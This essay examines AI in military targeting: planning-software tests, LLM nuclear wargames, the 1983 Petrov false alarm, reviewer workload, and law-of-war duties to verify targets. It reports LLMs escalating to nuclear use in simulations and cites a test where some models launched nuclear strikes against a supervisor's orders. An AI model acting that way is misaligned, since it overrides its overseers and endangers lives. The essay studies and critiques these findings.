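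That check could take a lot of work. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. According to the Air Force Test Center, which carried the same article as Henley, the software was about as accurate as the human teams. In one case, 70% of a program's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. With 300 options per problem, the adjustment would cut the invalid ones from 90 to fewer than 30. Nobody would read all 300, so the software would also have to choose which few a commander sees.

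The DASH 3 result, which looks much better for the machines, compares the best system with typical human performance. A fairer test would compare the best system with the best human team, or the average system with the average team. Colonel John Ohlund, who announced the result, directs the office responsible for the experiments. In his remarks, he did not say who judged the plans or whether the judges knew which ones came from software. He also said that his team had observed no hallucinations (invented content). Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts this with other recent Air Force tests, in which planning algorithms made subtle errors.

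If the human score of 48% is accurate, people wrote unworkable plans about half the time, and those who check machine plans would presumably come from the same pool. They could still be good reviewers, because checking whether an aircraft has enough fuel may be easier than planning its route. The DASH figures measure only the plans, so they don't show how many of the software's bad plans a person would have caught.

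A workable plan can also have the wrong target. At Minab, the missiles had the range and reached the building, so a plan for that strike might well have passed this kind of test.

### Language models as heads of state

LLM wargames have attracted far more publicity, mostly because some of the models used nuclear weapons. The early results came from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) and *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024). *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) followed in February with a set of simulated nuclear crises. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, is a much larger test, but it uses multiple-choice questions and isn't really a wargame.

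| Study | Models | Size | Choices | Nuclear results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2, GPT-4-Base | 150 simulations | 27 actions | 0–0.21% of actions; about 7% for GPT-4-Base |
| Lamparth and colleagues | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o | 80 games per set-up; 48 human teams | 21 actions | No nuclear option |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | 30 actions | Tactical use in 95% of games |
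| Jensen and colleagues | Eight American and Chinese models | About 380,000 answers | 5 in a crisis | Threats in 8–22% of crisis answers; use in under 2% |

In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an invented country for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy could send messages and take up to three actions, from a trade agreement to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use. In a scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. No model de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks, but GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons. GPT-4-Base, which used them most often, had no training in following instructions or avoiding harm, and Rivera and colleagues don't consider it representative of models in real use.

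Lamparth and colleagues compared how 214 national security experts and several LLMs handled a fictional crisis between American warships and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The LLMs separately simulated teams in the same two-move game that the experts played. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The models were more likely than the human experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more inclined to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting. Even after a de-escalatory first move, the human teams had a 65% chance of choosing aggressive actions in the second, compared with 73% to 86% for the models.

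The simulated advisers rarely disagreed with one another. Describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the models' choices. An officer who asks one of these models to play a reckless enemy may therefore see much the same moves as if they had asked for a cautious one. All three models are now old, so the test needs repeating with newer ones.

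### Nuclear weapons in 20 of 21 games

In Payne's games, two models lead rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Every turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts the opponent's move, announces an intention and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides move at once. The 30 available actions range from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

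At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% included threats of strategic nuclear attack. Claude used tactical weapons in 86% of its appearances, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats did little to make opponents back down, and the other side de-escalated only a quarter of the time after a nuclear-level action.

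All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents in the game sometimes replace a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. It had chosen slightly less extreme actions both times, though one was a campaign of nuclear strikes.

GPT-5.2's results depended heavily on deadlines. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Payne reasonably concludes that a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so they may not explain the whole difference. They also limited the number of turns, not the time the model had to think about each move. The results show what a model does when it is about to lose, but not how people review evidence in a hurry.

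The rules help explain the high rates. The side that takes the more escalatory action generally gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game. The critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that this links aggression to winning, and that the accident rule then forces players to escalate further. This is a strong objection to treating 95% as a natural rate of nuclear use, but a weaker one to the finding that the models behaved differently from one another, because they all played by the same rules.

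Jensen and colleagues found much lower rates. They asked models to recommend one of five responses to a crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use, and ran each question five times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use, although its predecessor Claude Sonnet 4 had readily used tactical nuclear weapons in Payne's games.

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so two players made roughly 31 decisions per game. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the rewards for escalation and an opponent that strikes back.

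The models' multiple-choice answers were also unstable, with all five runs agreeing on only 43% of the crisis questions. Models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when placed in North Korea's position, but in 10% when placed in America's. This difference may partly reflect real doctrine, since some states do threaten early nuclear use. Adding sentences that described a risk to the state's survival and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option increased the rate of nuclear choices by 4 to 8 percentage points in three of the eight models.

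*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2025 test of 12 models. In the test, some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning ability did not prevent this.

### Why a model's play does not predict a government's conduct

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement under pressure. Players' careers, fears and habits influence how they play, and organisers learn a great deal from asking them afterwards why they acted as they did. A game between two LLMs produces data about LLMs rather than about human judgement.

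Panda and Reddie also suggest that the models escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Strategists have written many books about threats and resolve, but much less about how to accept a defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts seldom appear in training data. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

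A government also has more than one decision-maker. Its ministers, generals and allies disagree and leak to newspapers, and some of them refuse to go along. Lamparth and colleagues' agreeable advisers did none of this. Payne adds that the people who managed the Cuban missile crisis were afraid, and that models may lack whatever restraint fear provides.

The tests are more relevant to the advice a government receives. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will control the use of nuclear weapons, but an LLM could still draft the options those humans consider. If a crisis team asks for four options and the model regularly includes a nuclear threat, the threat may start to look like a normal choice. An agency can't estimate its own risk from these tables, because a deployed system has its own instructions, documents and tools.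 The agency would have to test that system.

### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a command centre near Moscow, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said that he doubted the United States would start a war with five missiles and that he did not fully trust the new satellites. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches, but it could not yet have detected missiles beyond the horizon. No missiles arrived, and investigators later attributed the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

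The Petrov incident shows the value of delay. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so there was time for someone to question the warning and for radar to contradict it. Popular accounts often say that Petrov prevented a nuclear war, but that is less clear, because he did not control any missiles and his superiors might have doubted the warning too.

Shorter decision cycles could remove that time. Suppose two hostile neighbours have missiles that arrive within minutes, and one country's image-recognition software labels a column of trucks across the border as rocket launchers leaving their base. A drone could check the label in twenty minutes. But that country's staff believe the neighbour can find and hit their own launchers in five, so they move those launchers out at once. The neighbour's software correctly detects the movement, and its staff now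 have a real warning and the same five minutes to respond. Even with a human approving every step, they may attack in what they sincerely believe is self-defence, because the other side acted on an unchecked label.

The number of false warnings that people act on depends on how long they can wait. A second sensor might, for example, disprove 95 of every 100 false warnings but need ten minutes to do so. A country that waits fifteen minutes would then be left with five false warnings, while one that must decide in five minutes would face all 100.

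In 86% of Payne's games, at least one accident made an action more extreme than intended, and the opponent couldn't tell it was an accident. Some models then tried to exploit the impression their own accident had made. But Payne set the chance of an accident in the rules, at 5% to 15% for each nuclear-level action, so the games can't show how often real accidents would happen. They also don't vary how long a player has to check a warning. Jensen and colleagues' fixed options don't include asking for more information, which was perhaps the most important option in 1983.

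### When faster analysis leaves more time

Faster analysis can also expose a false alarm. If a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and staff need 15 to compare the satellite data with other evidence, leaders have 15 minutes left. Software that makes the comparison in one minute would leave them 29. A program that checked the position of the sun against the satellites' line of sight might have identified the cause of the 1983 warning almost immediately.

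This is a good reply, and it shows that speed is not dangerous in itself. But the argument holds only if the software checks the warning against independent evidence. A faster program given the same faulty satellite data would produce the same false alarm sooner. The summary for leaders must also keep any reason for doubt, such as the radar having detected nothing.

Faster planning also helps human review only if someone keeps the saved time free for it. In DASH 3, software cut planning from about 19 minutes to less than one, and a commander could use the roughly 18 minutes saved to check the target. Ohlund had earlier described a different benefit, saying the output of DASH 2 would let commanders "execute multiple kill chains simultaneously". That is a reasonable aim in an air battle, but the people who handle warnings of a nuclear attack may use their time differently.

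A rival can't easily tell which use a country intends, because software that checks warnings quickly may look much like software that finds targets quickly. The country can reduce the pressure on itself by making its launchers hard to destroy, for example by hiding or dispersing them before a crisis. Leaders who expect their forces to survive a first attack can afford to wait for the drone.

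## The case for speed and the limits of review

Few officers ever handle a warning of nuclear attack. For the rest, waiting has an obvious cost, because a rocket launcher that drives away while a lawyer is still reading may fire on a town that evening. The case for faster decision cycles starts from examples like this and has roughly four premises:

1. Targets move, so a correct decision is useless if it comes too late.
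2. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
3. AI shortens the analysis that comes before a decision.
4. Staff can spend the time saved on judgement, so faster decisions need not be worse ones.

The first three are true of much of what armed forces do. The fourth matters most for human review and has the least supporting evidence.

### Launchers, factories and incoming missiles

Some targets move, and an hour-long review would be no use for them. About three months into the Iran war, Jack Shanahan, who first led Project Maven, said in the Council on Foreign Relations panel discussion *AI, Drones, and the Iran War* that nominating and approving a dynamic target can take "single-digit minutes".

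But many targets, such as factories, don't move. The White House's count for the Iran campaign includes 1,450 targets in Iranian industry. There can be good reason to hit some buildings quickly in the first hours or days of a war, because the people or missiles inside may leave. That doesn't explain why a decision about a site that has been there for ten years must be made the same day.

Missile defence is a better argument for speed than the targeting of buildings. Aaron McLean, a national security analyst for CBS News, pointed out that when hundreds of drones and missiles arrive within a few hours, no human team can decide in real time which ones to intercept. He is surely right, but an air-defence crew has a narrower question to answer than a targeteer. The crew is judging an object already flying towards a city and doesn't have to work out whether a building is a clinic, though Patriot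 crews still got the narrower question wrong in 2003.

The second premise comes from Boyd's loop. Lyngaas (2026) writes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that whoever gets through the loop quickest has an advantage. Critics of military AI often accept this. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) warns about autonomous weapons but grants that AI has real military value because it processes information faster than any human team can. War on the Rocks' *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* describes the competitive version of the argument, that the West will eventually lose if it fails to match its rivals' pace, and calls this reasoning incomplete but not necessarily wrong.

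The premise works better for single engagements than for whole wars. American forces struck far faster than Iran could, but according to Shanahan, Iran gave up the conventional contest at the start and sent thousands of cheap drones, which as far as he could tell had no AI. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios's sources as saying that Admiral Cooper had told his superiors by July that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

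Nobody knows how a slower campaign would have gone, so the Iran war doesn't refute the premise. But it weakens the idea that more strikes per day are valuable in themselves. Shanahan asked what purpose hitting a thousand targets a day served when hitting the right ten might be enough.

### Why the whole process cannot shrink to seconds

The third premise has the best support. In a statement broadcast on Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Cooper said AI tools can turn work that took "hours, and sometimes even days, into seconds". But Montgomery, the retired admiral, told CBS News that the turnaround for the next strike could be under four hours. They were probably timing different things, since sorting data is only one part of preparing a strike.

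Faster searching and sorting can shorten a process only so far if people still have to judge the results. Suppose a process takes ten hours, of which staff spend eight searching and sorting and two judging what they found. Software that searches and sorts 100 times faster cuts the eight hours to about five minutes. The whole process then takes a little over two hours, so it is about five times faster, not 100 times. Even infinitely fast software could not bring it below two hours. A headquarters that gets the whole process down to minutes must therefore have cut the time spent judging too, or done the judging earlier.

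Speed also creates work. In Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), Jon Lindsay, a former US Navy intelligence officer who studies strategic technology, argues that seeing farther and hitting faster greatly increases the amount of information a military has to process. Each extra strike needs a weapon, a route, a damage estimate beforehand and an assessment afterwards. Software can help with all of these, but people then have more software to check.

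### Where the saved time goes

In the first days of the Iran campaign, Central Command's spokesperson, Captain Hawkins, told Manson that AI freed analysts to concentrate on "higher-level analysis and verification". This is a sensible way to divide the work, but two months later Manson told GZERO Media that the process was moving so fast that people were losing the ability to verify or cross-check.

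In a 2022 article in the journal *International Security*, Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb had given a theoretical reason to want more human effort. They treat AI as a machine for prediction, meaning that it uses the information it has to fill in what is missing. A decision also needs judgement about what matters and which mistakes are worse. When prediction becomes easier, organisations make many more predictions, and somebody has to judge what to do about each one. Human judgement therefore becomes more important as the machines improve.

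A simple rule shows the difference. Software might estimate the probability *p* that a shed is a military depot. If a commander thinks that hitting a civilian building is nine times as bad as leaving a depot alone, a strike makes sense only when *p* is greater than 9 × (1 − *p*), which means above 90%. Software can estimate *p*, but a person has to choose the nine. (The law of war adds limits that no such trade-off can override.)

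The article in War on the Rocks gives a harder case, in which intelligence has found an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths and a strike would be lawful. He is also in secret talks with a faction that may accept a ceasefire, and he is about to leave for an unknown destination. With faster analysis, the decision-maker would learn all this sooner but would still have to judge whether killing him is worth ending the talks.

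Goldfarb and Lindsay show that judgement becomes more valuable, but not that armies will provide more of it. A targeteer with an eight-hour day might now prepare ten targets, spending 36 minutes gathering material for each and 12 minutes judging it. If software cuts the gathering to six minutes, the same person could do any of the following:

| Targets a day | Gathering, per target | Judging, per target |
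|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 26 | 6 minutes | about 12 minutes |
| 48 | 6 minutes | 4 minutes |

The headquarters spends all the saved time on judgement in the first row and on more targets in the second. In the third, it also takes time away from judgement. The software is the same in every row, so the result depends on what the commander asks for.

Shanahan told the Council on Foreign Relations panel that he would love targeteers and analysts to get time back for review, but was no longer sure they would, because the pressure to "do more, do more, do more" had become intense. In his experience, about two weeks into every American conflict, commanders start asking for more targets.

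Feldstein's account in O'Connor's article of 26 November supports the same conclusion. He said that militaries currently deploy these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible, and that the time operators have to review them is "exceedingly small". If he is right, commanders are using at least some of the saved time for more strikes. Neither he nor Hawkins gave measurements, so the fourth premise depends on two opposing descriptions. According to an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, faster generation matters even if every target is lawful, because an army can then attack many more of them.

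### Fifty reviewers

Even a commander who wants careful review has a limited number of people to do it. The size of the review staff is not public, so the numbers in this part are illustrative. Fifty reviewers working eight hours each have 24,000 minutes a day between them. The table divides that time by three daily totals: the average number of American strikes in the first 38 days of the Iran war, and Manson's two figures for what Maven could process before and after it had LLMs.

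| Targets a day | Time per target, all checks together | Each of five equal checks |
|---|---|---|
| 340 | 71 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 1,000 | 24 minutes | 4.8 minutes |
| 5,000 | 4.8 minutes | just under a minute |

The middle column shows the total time available for all checks on a target, including those by the analyst, the imagery specialist and the lawyer. At 5,000 targets, dividing that time evenly among five kinds of reviewer gives each about 58 seconds per target, with no allowance for meetings or breaks. That is longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described, but too short to open an informant's report and check for anything the summary left out.

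The first row is much less alarming. If reviewers saw only the targets that forces went on to strike, fifty people could review them reasonably well. But they also have to read the nominations they reject, so their workload depends on the total number of nominations. Software can increase that number with little extra effort, even when there are no additional aircraft to carry out the strikes.

Reviewers can work in parallel, but a single commander approves the strikes, so averages like Feldstein's roughly seventy seconds per strike are meaningful at that stage. Shanahan said that a three-star officer usually decides which nominated targets to hit. If that officer looked at 1,000 targets one by one over a twelve-hour day, each would get 43 seconds. In practice, Shanahan explained, the officer relies on a team of professionals and discusses most targets with them only briefly. Much of the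 scrutiny therefore depends on whether someone on that team had the full 24 minutes.

### Targets reviewed before the war

This limit mostly does not apply to targets that staff review in peacetime. In a year of 250 working days, the same fifty people have 100,000 hours. They could spend nearly eight hours on each of 13,000 targets before a war began, and a thousand strikes on the first day would then not require rushed review. This is probably the best defence of the pace of the opening strikes in Iran, if much of the target list really did date from before the war.

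Reviews go out of date, though. If 1% of sites change their use each year, 130 of the 13,000 will have changed within a year. Updating the reviews takes little time by comparison. At five minutes per site, the fifty reviewers could recheck them all in less than three days. But they would have to ask what has changed at each site and look at new information to answer. The school at Minab was reviewed several times without anyone correcting its record.

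An earlier review can also make the final one less careful. Shanahan said he was assuming that the Minab site got its approval very quickly because it was on the standing list. An officer with a thousand targets to approve would understandably spend the time on the unfamiliar ones.

Once a headquarters has used up the targets it reviewed slowly before the war, perhaps by the third week of fighting, it must find new ones that nobody has reviewed. The demand for targets may still be as strong as it was on the first day.

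### Why queues grow before anyone is overloaded

An average of 24 minutes per target also leaves out the waiting that occurs when cases arrive unevenly. A reviewer may have nothing to do at nine o'clock and six urgent nominations at ten, and can't use the idle time at nine to review them.

A standard queueing model shows how quickly this becomes a problem. One reviewer clears an average of 12 cases an hour, or one every five minutes, but the time per case varies widely and new cases arrive at random. The mean time from arrival to decision is 1/(μ − λ) hours, where μ is the average number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and λ is the average number that arrive. The last column of the table gives the share of cases that take longer than 20 minutes, which is how long the launcher in the hypothetical compound might stay.

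| Arrivals an hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Mean time to clear a case | Cases that take over 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 72% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 85% |

In theory, the reviewer can keep up in every row. But going from 11 arrivals an hour to 11.5 doubles the delay, and at 12 or more the backlog keeps growing for as long as that rate continues. Real queues will differ from the model. Delays would be longer if a satellite pass delivered 300 images at once, and shorter if a planner scheduled nominations evenly through the day.

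A manager looking at the last row may be tempted to shorten the reviews. If the reviewer spends an average of four minutes on each case instead of five, the mean time to clear a case falls from 120 minutes to about 17. The improvement would show up on a dashboard by the afternoon, but any additional mistakes might not come to light for months, if ever, so review could get worse without anyone deciding that it doesn't matter.

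### How many errors get through

If 50 of 1,000 target nominations are wrong, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors let 10 through, and those who catch 40% let 30 through. These catch rates are assumptions, because nobody has published real ones for targeteers and experiments on time pressure have given mixed results.

More nominations and hastier review both increase the number of errors that get through, and the two effects multiply. If the headquarters goes from 1,000 nominations a day to 5,000, with the same 5% error rate, 250 will be wrong. If reviewers, now hurried, catch only 40% of those instead of 80%, 150 errors will get through each day instead of 10, a fifteenfold increase from five times as many nominations. To bring that back to 10 without improving the review, the software would have to make only one error in every 300 nominations, instead of one in 20.

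Better software could conceivably achieve that. It could also make such a fast review reasonable, and insisting on 24 minutes for every target regardless of the error rate wastes reviewers' time. But a command would have to know the software's error rate before relying on it. Shanahan wants a comparison of how people and machines perform separately and together. He recalled that in Project Maven's early days he sometimes felt he and his colleagues were setting a higher bar for machines than for people. Such a comparison would give a command the software's error rate and a fair standard to judge it by.

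### More reviewers or fewer strikes

Adding staff is the simplest answer, and it shortens queues considerably. If cases arrive at 11.5 an hour and a second reviewer shares the queue with the first, the mean time to clear a case falls from 120 minutes to about six and a half. Expanding capacity is more expensive, since keeping 24 minutes of review per target at 5,000 targets a day would take 250 reviewers instead of 50.

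That goes against much of the reason for buying the software. Stanley told Congress that in Iraq and Afghanistan "scaling operations meant scaling people", and presented the end of that as progress. Trained people are also scarce. Shanahan said Central Command probably didn't have enough targeting experts and that the military as a whole doesn't either. There are also few specialists in responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the Pentagon division that helps staff with responsible AI guidance had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

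The other obvious answer is to strike more slowly. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants governments to keep the speed and scale of military systems within the "cognitive capacities of users", and calls for a moratorium until governments meet this and other conditions. A narrower rule would set a minimum review time. At 20 minutes per target, fifty reviewers could clear 1,200 nominations a day, more than the number of strikes on the first day of the Iran war. The rule would mostly limit how many nominations a headquarters accepts from its software, and might not reduce strikes much.

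A minimum review time is a serious drawback when the target is about to fire. An exception for moving targets would mostly solve this problem, but it would also give commanders a reason to classify more targets as urgent. A minimum time doesn't guarantee a check, since a reviewer can leave a folder open for 20 minutes and read none of it. A delay seems easiest to justify for fixed targets, where waiting usually does little military harm.

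### Sorting by risk

Headquarters can also spend more time on the harder target nominations. Most nominations may be easy, such as a radar station in an empty desert, and need less attention than a shed beside a clinic. Software could score each nomination for risk and send the riskiest to the most experienced reviewers.

How well this works depends on how accurately the score predicts errors. In the example with 5,000 nominations and 250 errors, reviewing every target equally allows 4.8 minutes each and misses 150 errors. If reviewers instead spend 24 minutes on each of the 500 targets the software rates riskiest, they have less than three minutes for each of the other 4,500. This example assumes that they catch 80% of the errors in the first group and 30% in the second. If the software puts 200 of the 250 errors in the risky group, reviewers miss only 75, half as many as with equal review.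 If it sorts no better than chance, they miss about 162, slightly more than with no sorting.

A risk score based on a target's own record will miss targets whose records are wrong. The Minab site would probably have been rated low-risk because it had a military code, a long history and several past reviews. A better score would include the time since anyone last confirmed the building's use and the site's distance from homes or a playground. Staff could also fully review a random sample of low-risk targets each day to check whether the sorting still works.

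The article in War on the Rocks warns of a "triage trap", in which software determines which options a commander sees. Sorting targets for review is safer in this respect than sorting them for selection, as long as every target still gets some human attention. If targets sorted as low-risk go straight to approval, sorting for review becomes a trap too.

### Why two checks can fail together

Software can also check other software. Shanahan told the panel that AI could provide a second and third check before approval, for instance by flagging a public map that shows a school at the target's location. The War on the Rocks article proposes a standing "red team", an AI system that continually challenges the targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. Fatigue doesn't affect these checks, and they could cover all 5,000 nominations. But the article concedes that questioning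 a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved.

A second program, like a second human reviewer, helps much less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. If each program catches 80% of 50 errors and their misses are independent, about two errors will get past both, compared with ten if they miss the same ones.

Many more errors get through when both programs rely on the same bad database. Say that 30 of the 50 errors come from outdated records, such as a clinic still listed under the code for a depot. The first program compares the nomination with the database, the second compares the summary with it, and both find a match. Both programs have worked correctly and missed all 30 errors. They still catch nearly all of the other 20, so about 31 errors get through instead of two. A hundred more checks against the same database would still miss at least 30.

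One weak check that uses different evidence would help more. A current map of schools and clinics that revealed only half of the outdated records would cut the 30 to 15. The map needs its own source, because one built from the target database would contain the same mistakes.

Buying software from several companies gives only partial protection against errors. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that in May the Pentagon went from one authorised supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, without expanding its evaluation, workforce or legal capacity to match. Eight different models might make different mistakes in summarising a folder, but if the folder wrongly labels a building a supply depot, they will probably all repeat the error.

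A false statement in a widely distributed intelligence report can also mislead many human reviewers at once. Three senators have asked for an investigation of one such case, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. They cite a public report of an aborted military interdiction operation. According to that report, the operation followed intelligence distributed by US Special Operations Command Pacific that allegedly included false information generated by AI. The claim has not been independently confirmed, and the senators' statement doesn't explain how the problem was discovered.

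A check after the strike avoids the deadline. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing routines can produce the same errors faster. Amy McAuliffe, a former CIA official on the Council on Foreign Relations panel, said it is best practice for a unit that did not carry out the strike to assess the result. This assessment comes too late for the people in the building already struck, but it can correct the record before a planner uses it again.

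### The September hearing and the officials' reply

The dispute reached Congress on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the House's Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission. The notice for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, none of them a serving official: Feldstein; Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA; Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch; Joe Chapa, an ethics researcher at the University of Massachusetts Boston; and Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance.

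Witnesses told the commission that AI can influence the decisions leading to a strike while one person remains formally responsible for the final decision (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Mysyshyn said. She doubted that someone supervising several AI systems at once could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. In Ukraine, she said, AI has sped up decisions so much that some now take minutes when they used to take hours. She added that whoever gives the final approval often can't challenge the machine, because they know too little, have too little time or lack the means to do so.

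Officials had already addressed the role of humans. Lyngaas reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee in the spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions." Cooper said in March that humans would always decide what to shoot, what not to shoot and when. Hawkins called the software a set of tools that assist experts in a "rigorous process".

Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Hegseth was talking about who makes the decision, and Mysyshyn about whether that person can make it well. Shanahan agrees with the officials that a person must "absolutely, positively" check every target, but he immediately asks, as the critics do, how much time is enough.

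Some people who want the military to move faster also take seriously the question of whether human review can keep pace. CNAS (2026), a Washington research institute, argues that the United States must speed up its use of AI and keep it under human control. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the issue is how fast a country chooses to move despite the danger, or whether it can risk not doing so. He described the current approach as "sprint as fast as we can".

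## What the law of war requires of a reviewer

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, requires the people who plan or approve an attack to find out what they are attacking. It sets no minimum time for reviewing a target and has no special rule for targets proposed by software. Even when a human makes the decision, the review can break the law if that person skipped a check that was practical at the time. Lawyers disagree about what counts as practical when the commander's own schedule left no time for the check.

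### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the principle of distinction, forces may attack only combatants and military objectives. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, explains that a military objective must contribute effectively to military action, and that destroying it must offer a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In the hypothetical compound, the supply shed meets that test today, but the small guardhouse by the gate stopped meeting it when it became a clinic, even if the target database still lists it as a guardhouse.

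Proportionality limits attacks on lawful targets. A strike on the shed would be unlawful if the commander expected the harm to people at the clinic to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule concerns expected harm, and a commander who mistakes the clinic for an empty guardhouse may expect none. Orenstein argues that one must then ask whether staff checked enough before making the estimate.

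That duty to check is in Article 57, on precautions. People who plan or decide on an attack must do "everything feasible to verify" that the targets are neither civilians nor civilian objects. They must also take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods and, from planning through the strike itself, take "constant care" to spare civilians. Orenstein asks, for example, whether anyone reassessed the target at Minab between the first missile and the later ones, or whether staff had programmed all the missiles in advance.

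Several people can owe the duty at once. Orenstein assigns a share of it to Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the commanders who approve strikes. But he notes that a lawyer who reviewed only the old classification would not have found the error.

### Countries outside the treaty

Neither the United States nor Israel has ratified Additional Protocol I, but both are bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. Orenstein describes the definition of a military objective and the precautions in Article 57 as custom, and the Red Cross's database of customary rules lists precautions in attack as Rule 15. American and Israeli targeteers therefore have a duty to verify targets. Some officers said the Israeli army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking them, which the army disputes. If it did, that is hard to reconcile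 with the duty to verify.

The treaty also requires reviewers to presume, when in doubt, that something normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not contributing to military action. Until July 2023 the Pentagon's Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. Orenstein cites paragraph 5.4.3.2 of the updated Manual in support of presuming that schools are civilian. The Manual guides American forces, but it is not a treaty, and a later edition could drop the presumption.

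The presumption helps only if somebody has a doubt. A reviewer who sees "supply depot" on a screen, with coordinates and no warning, may have none. Orenstein writes that a working elementary school is not an ambiguous case. That is true of the building at Minab but not of the record Central Command's staff had. An outdated code can defeat the presumption by making a doubtful site look certain, so the duty to verify has to come first.

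### What counts as feasible

The United States has joined a protocol on incendiary weapons that defines feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. According to Orenstein, feasibility depends on the operation's conditions, the time available and the resources at hand. A headquarters with satellites and a week to spare must take more precautions than a patrol under fire.

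Lawyers ask what a reasonable commander would have decided in the same position with the same information, without the benefit of hindsight. But Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) write in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that an attack's legality can also depend on what the commander should have known.

Lawyers describe the law on honest mistakes differently. Orenstein treats distinction as an objective duty, so a strike on a school is on its face a violation. A sincere but careless belief that the school was a base does not make the strike lawful. But he adds that the United States accepts a reasonable, good-faith belief as enough. A reply in Just Security to a letter calling the Minab strike a likely violation similarly argues that a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable. On either view, a careless mistake is unlawful, so whether a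 strike was lawful can depend on how carefully the target was reviewed.

### The same shed with three kinds of evidence

Suppose software nominates a shed as a rocket store. The shed has stood there for years, nothing suggests that the rockets will leave tonight, and the reviewer has an hour to review the nomination.

It makes no legal difference that a machine proposed the target, as long as a person checks it. In the easiest case, the nomination comes with pictures taken that morning. The reviewer opens them and sees trucks by the shed and families queueing at the small building. The queue is a reason to treat that building as civilian, and perhaps to strike the shed at night or with a smaller weapon. The pictures can't show what is inside the shed, so the reviewer also needs evidence of its function, such as the informant's report. If the reviewer does all this and the supposed rockets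 turn out to be water pipes, the mistake was probably reasonable, but having the pictures attached would hardly make it reasonable if the reviewer never opened them.

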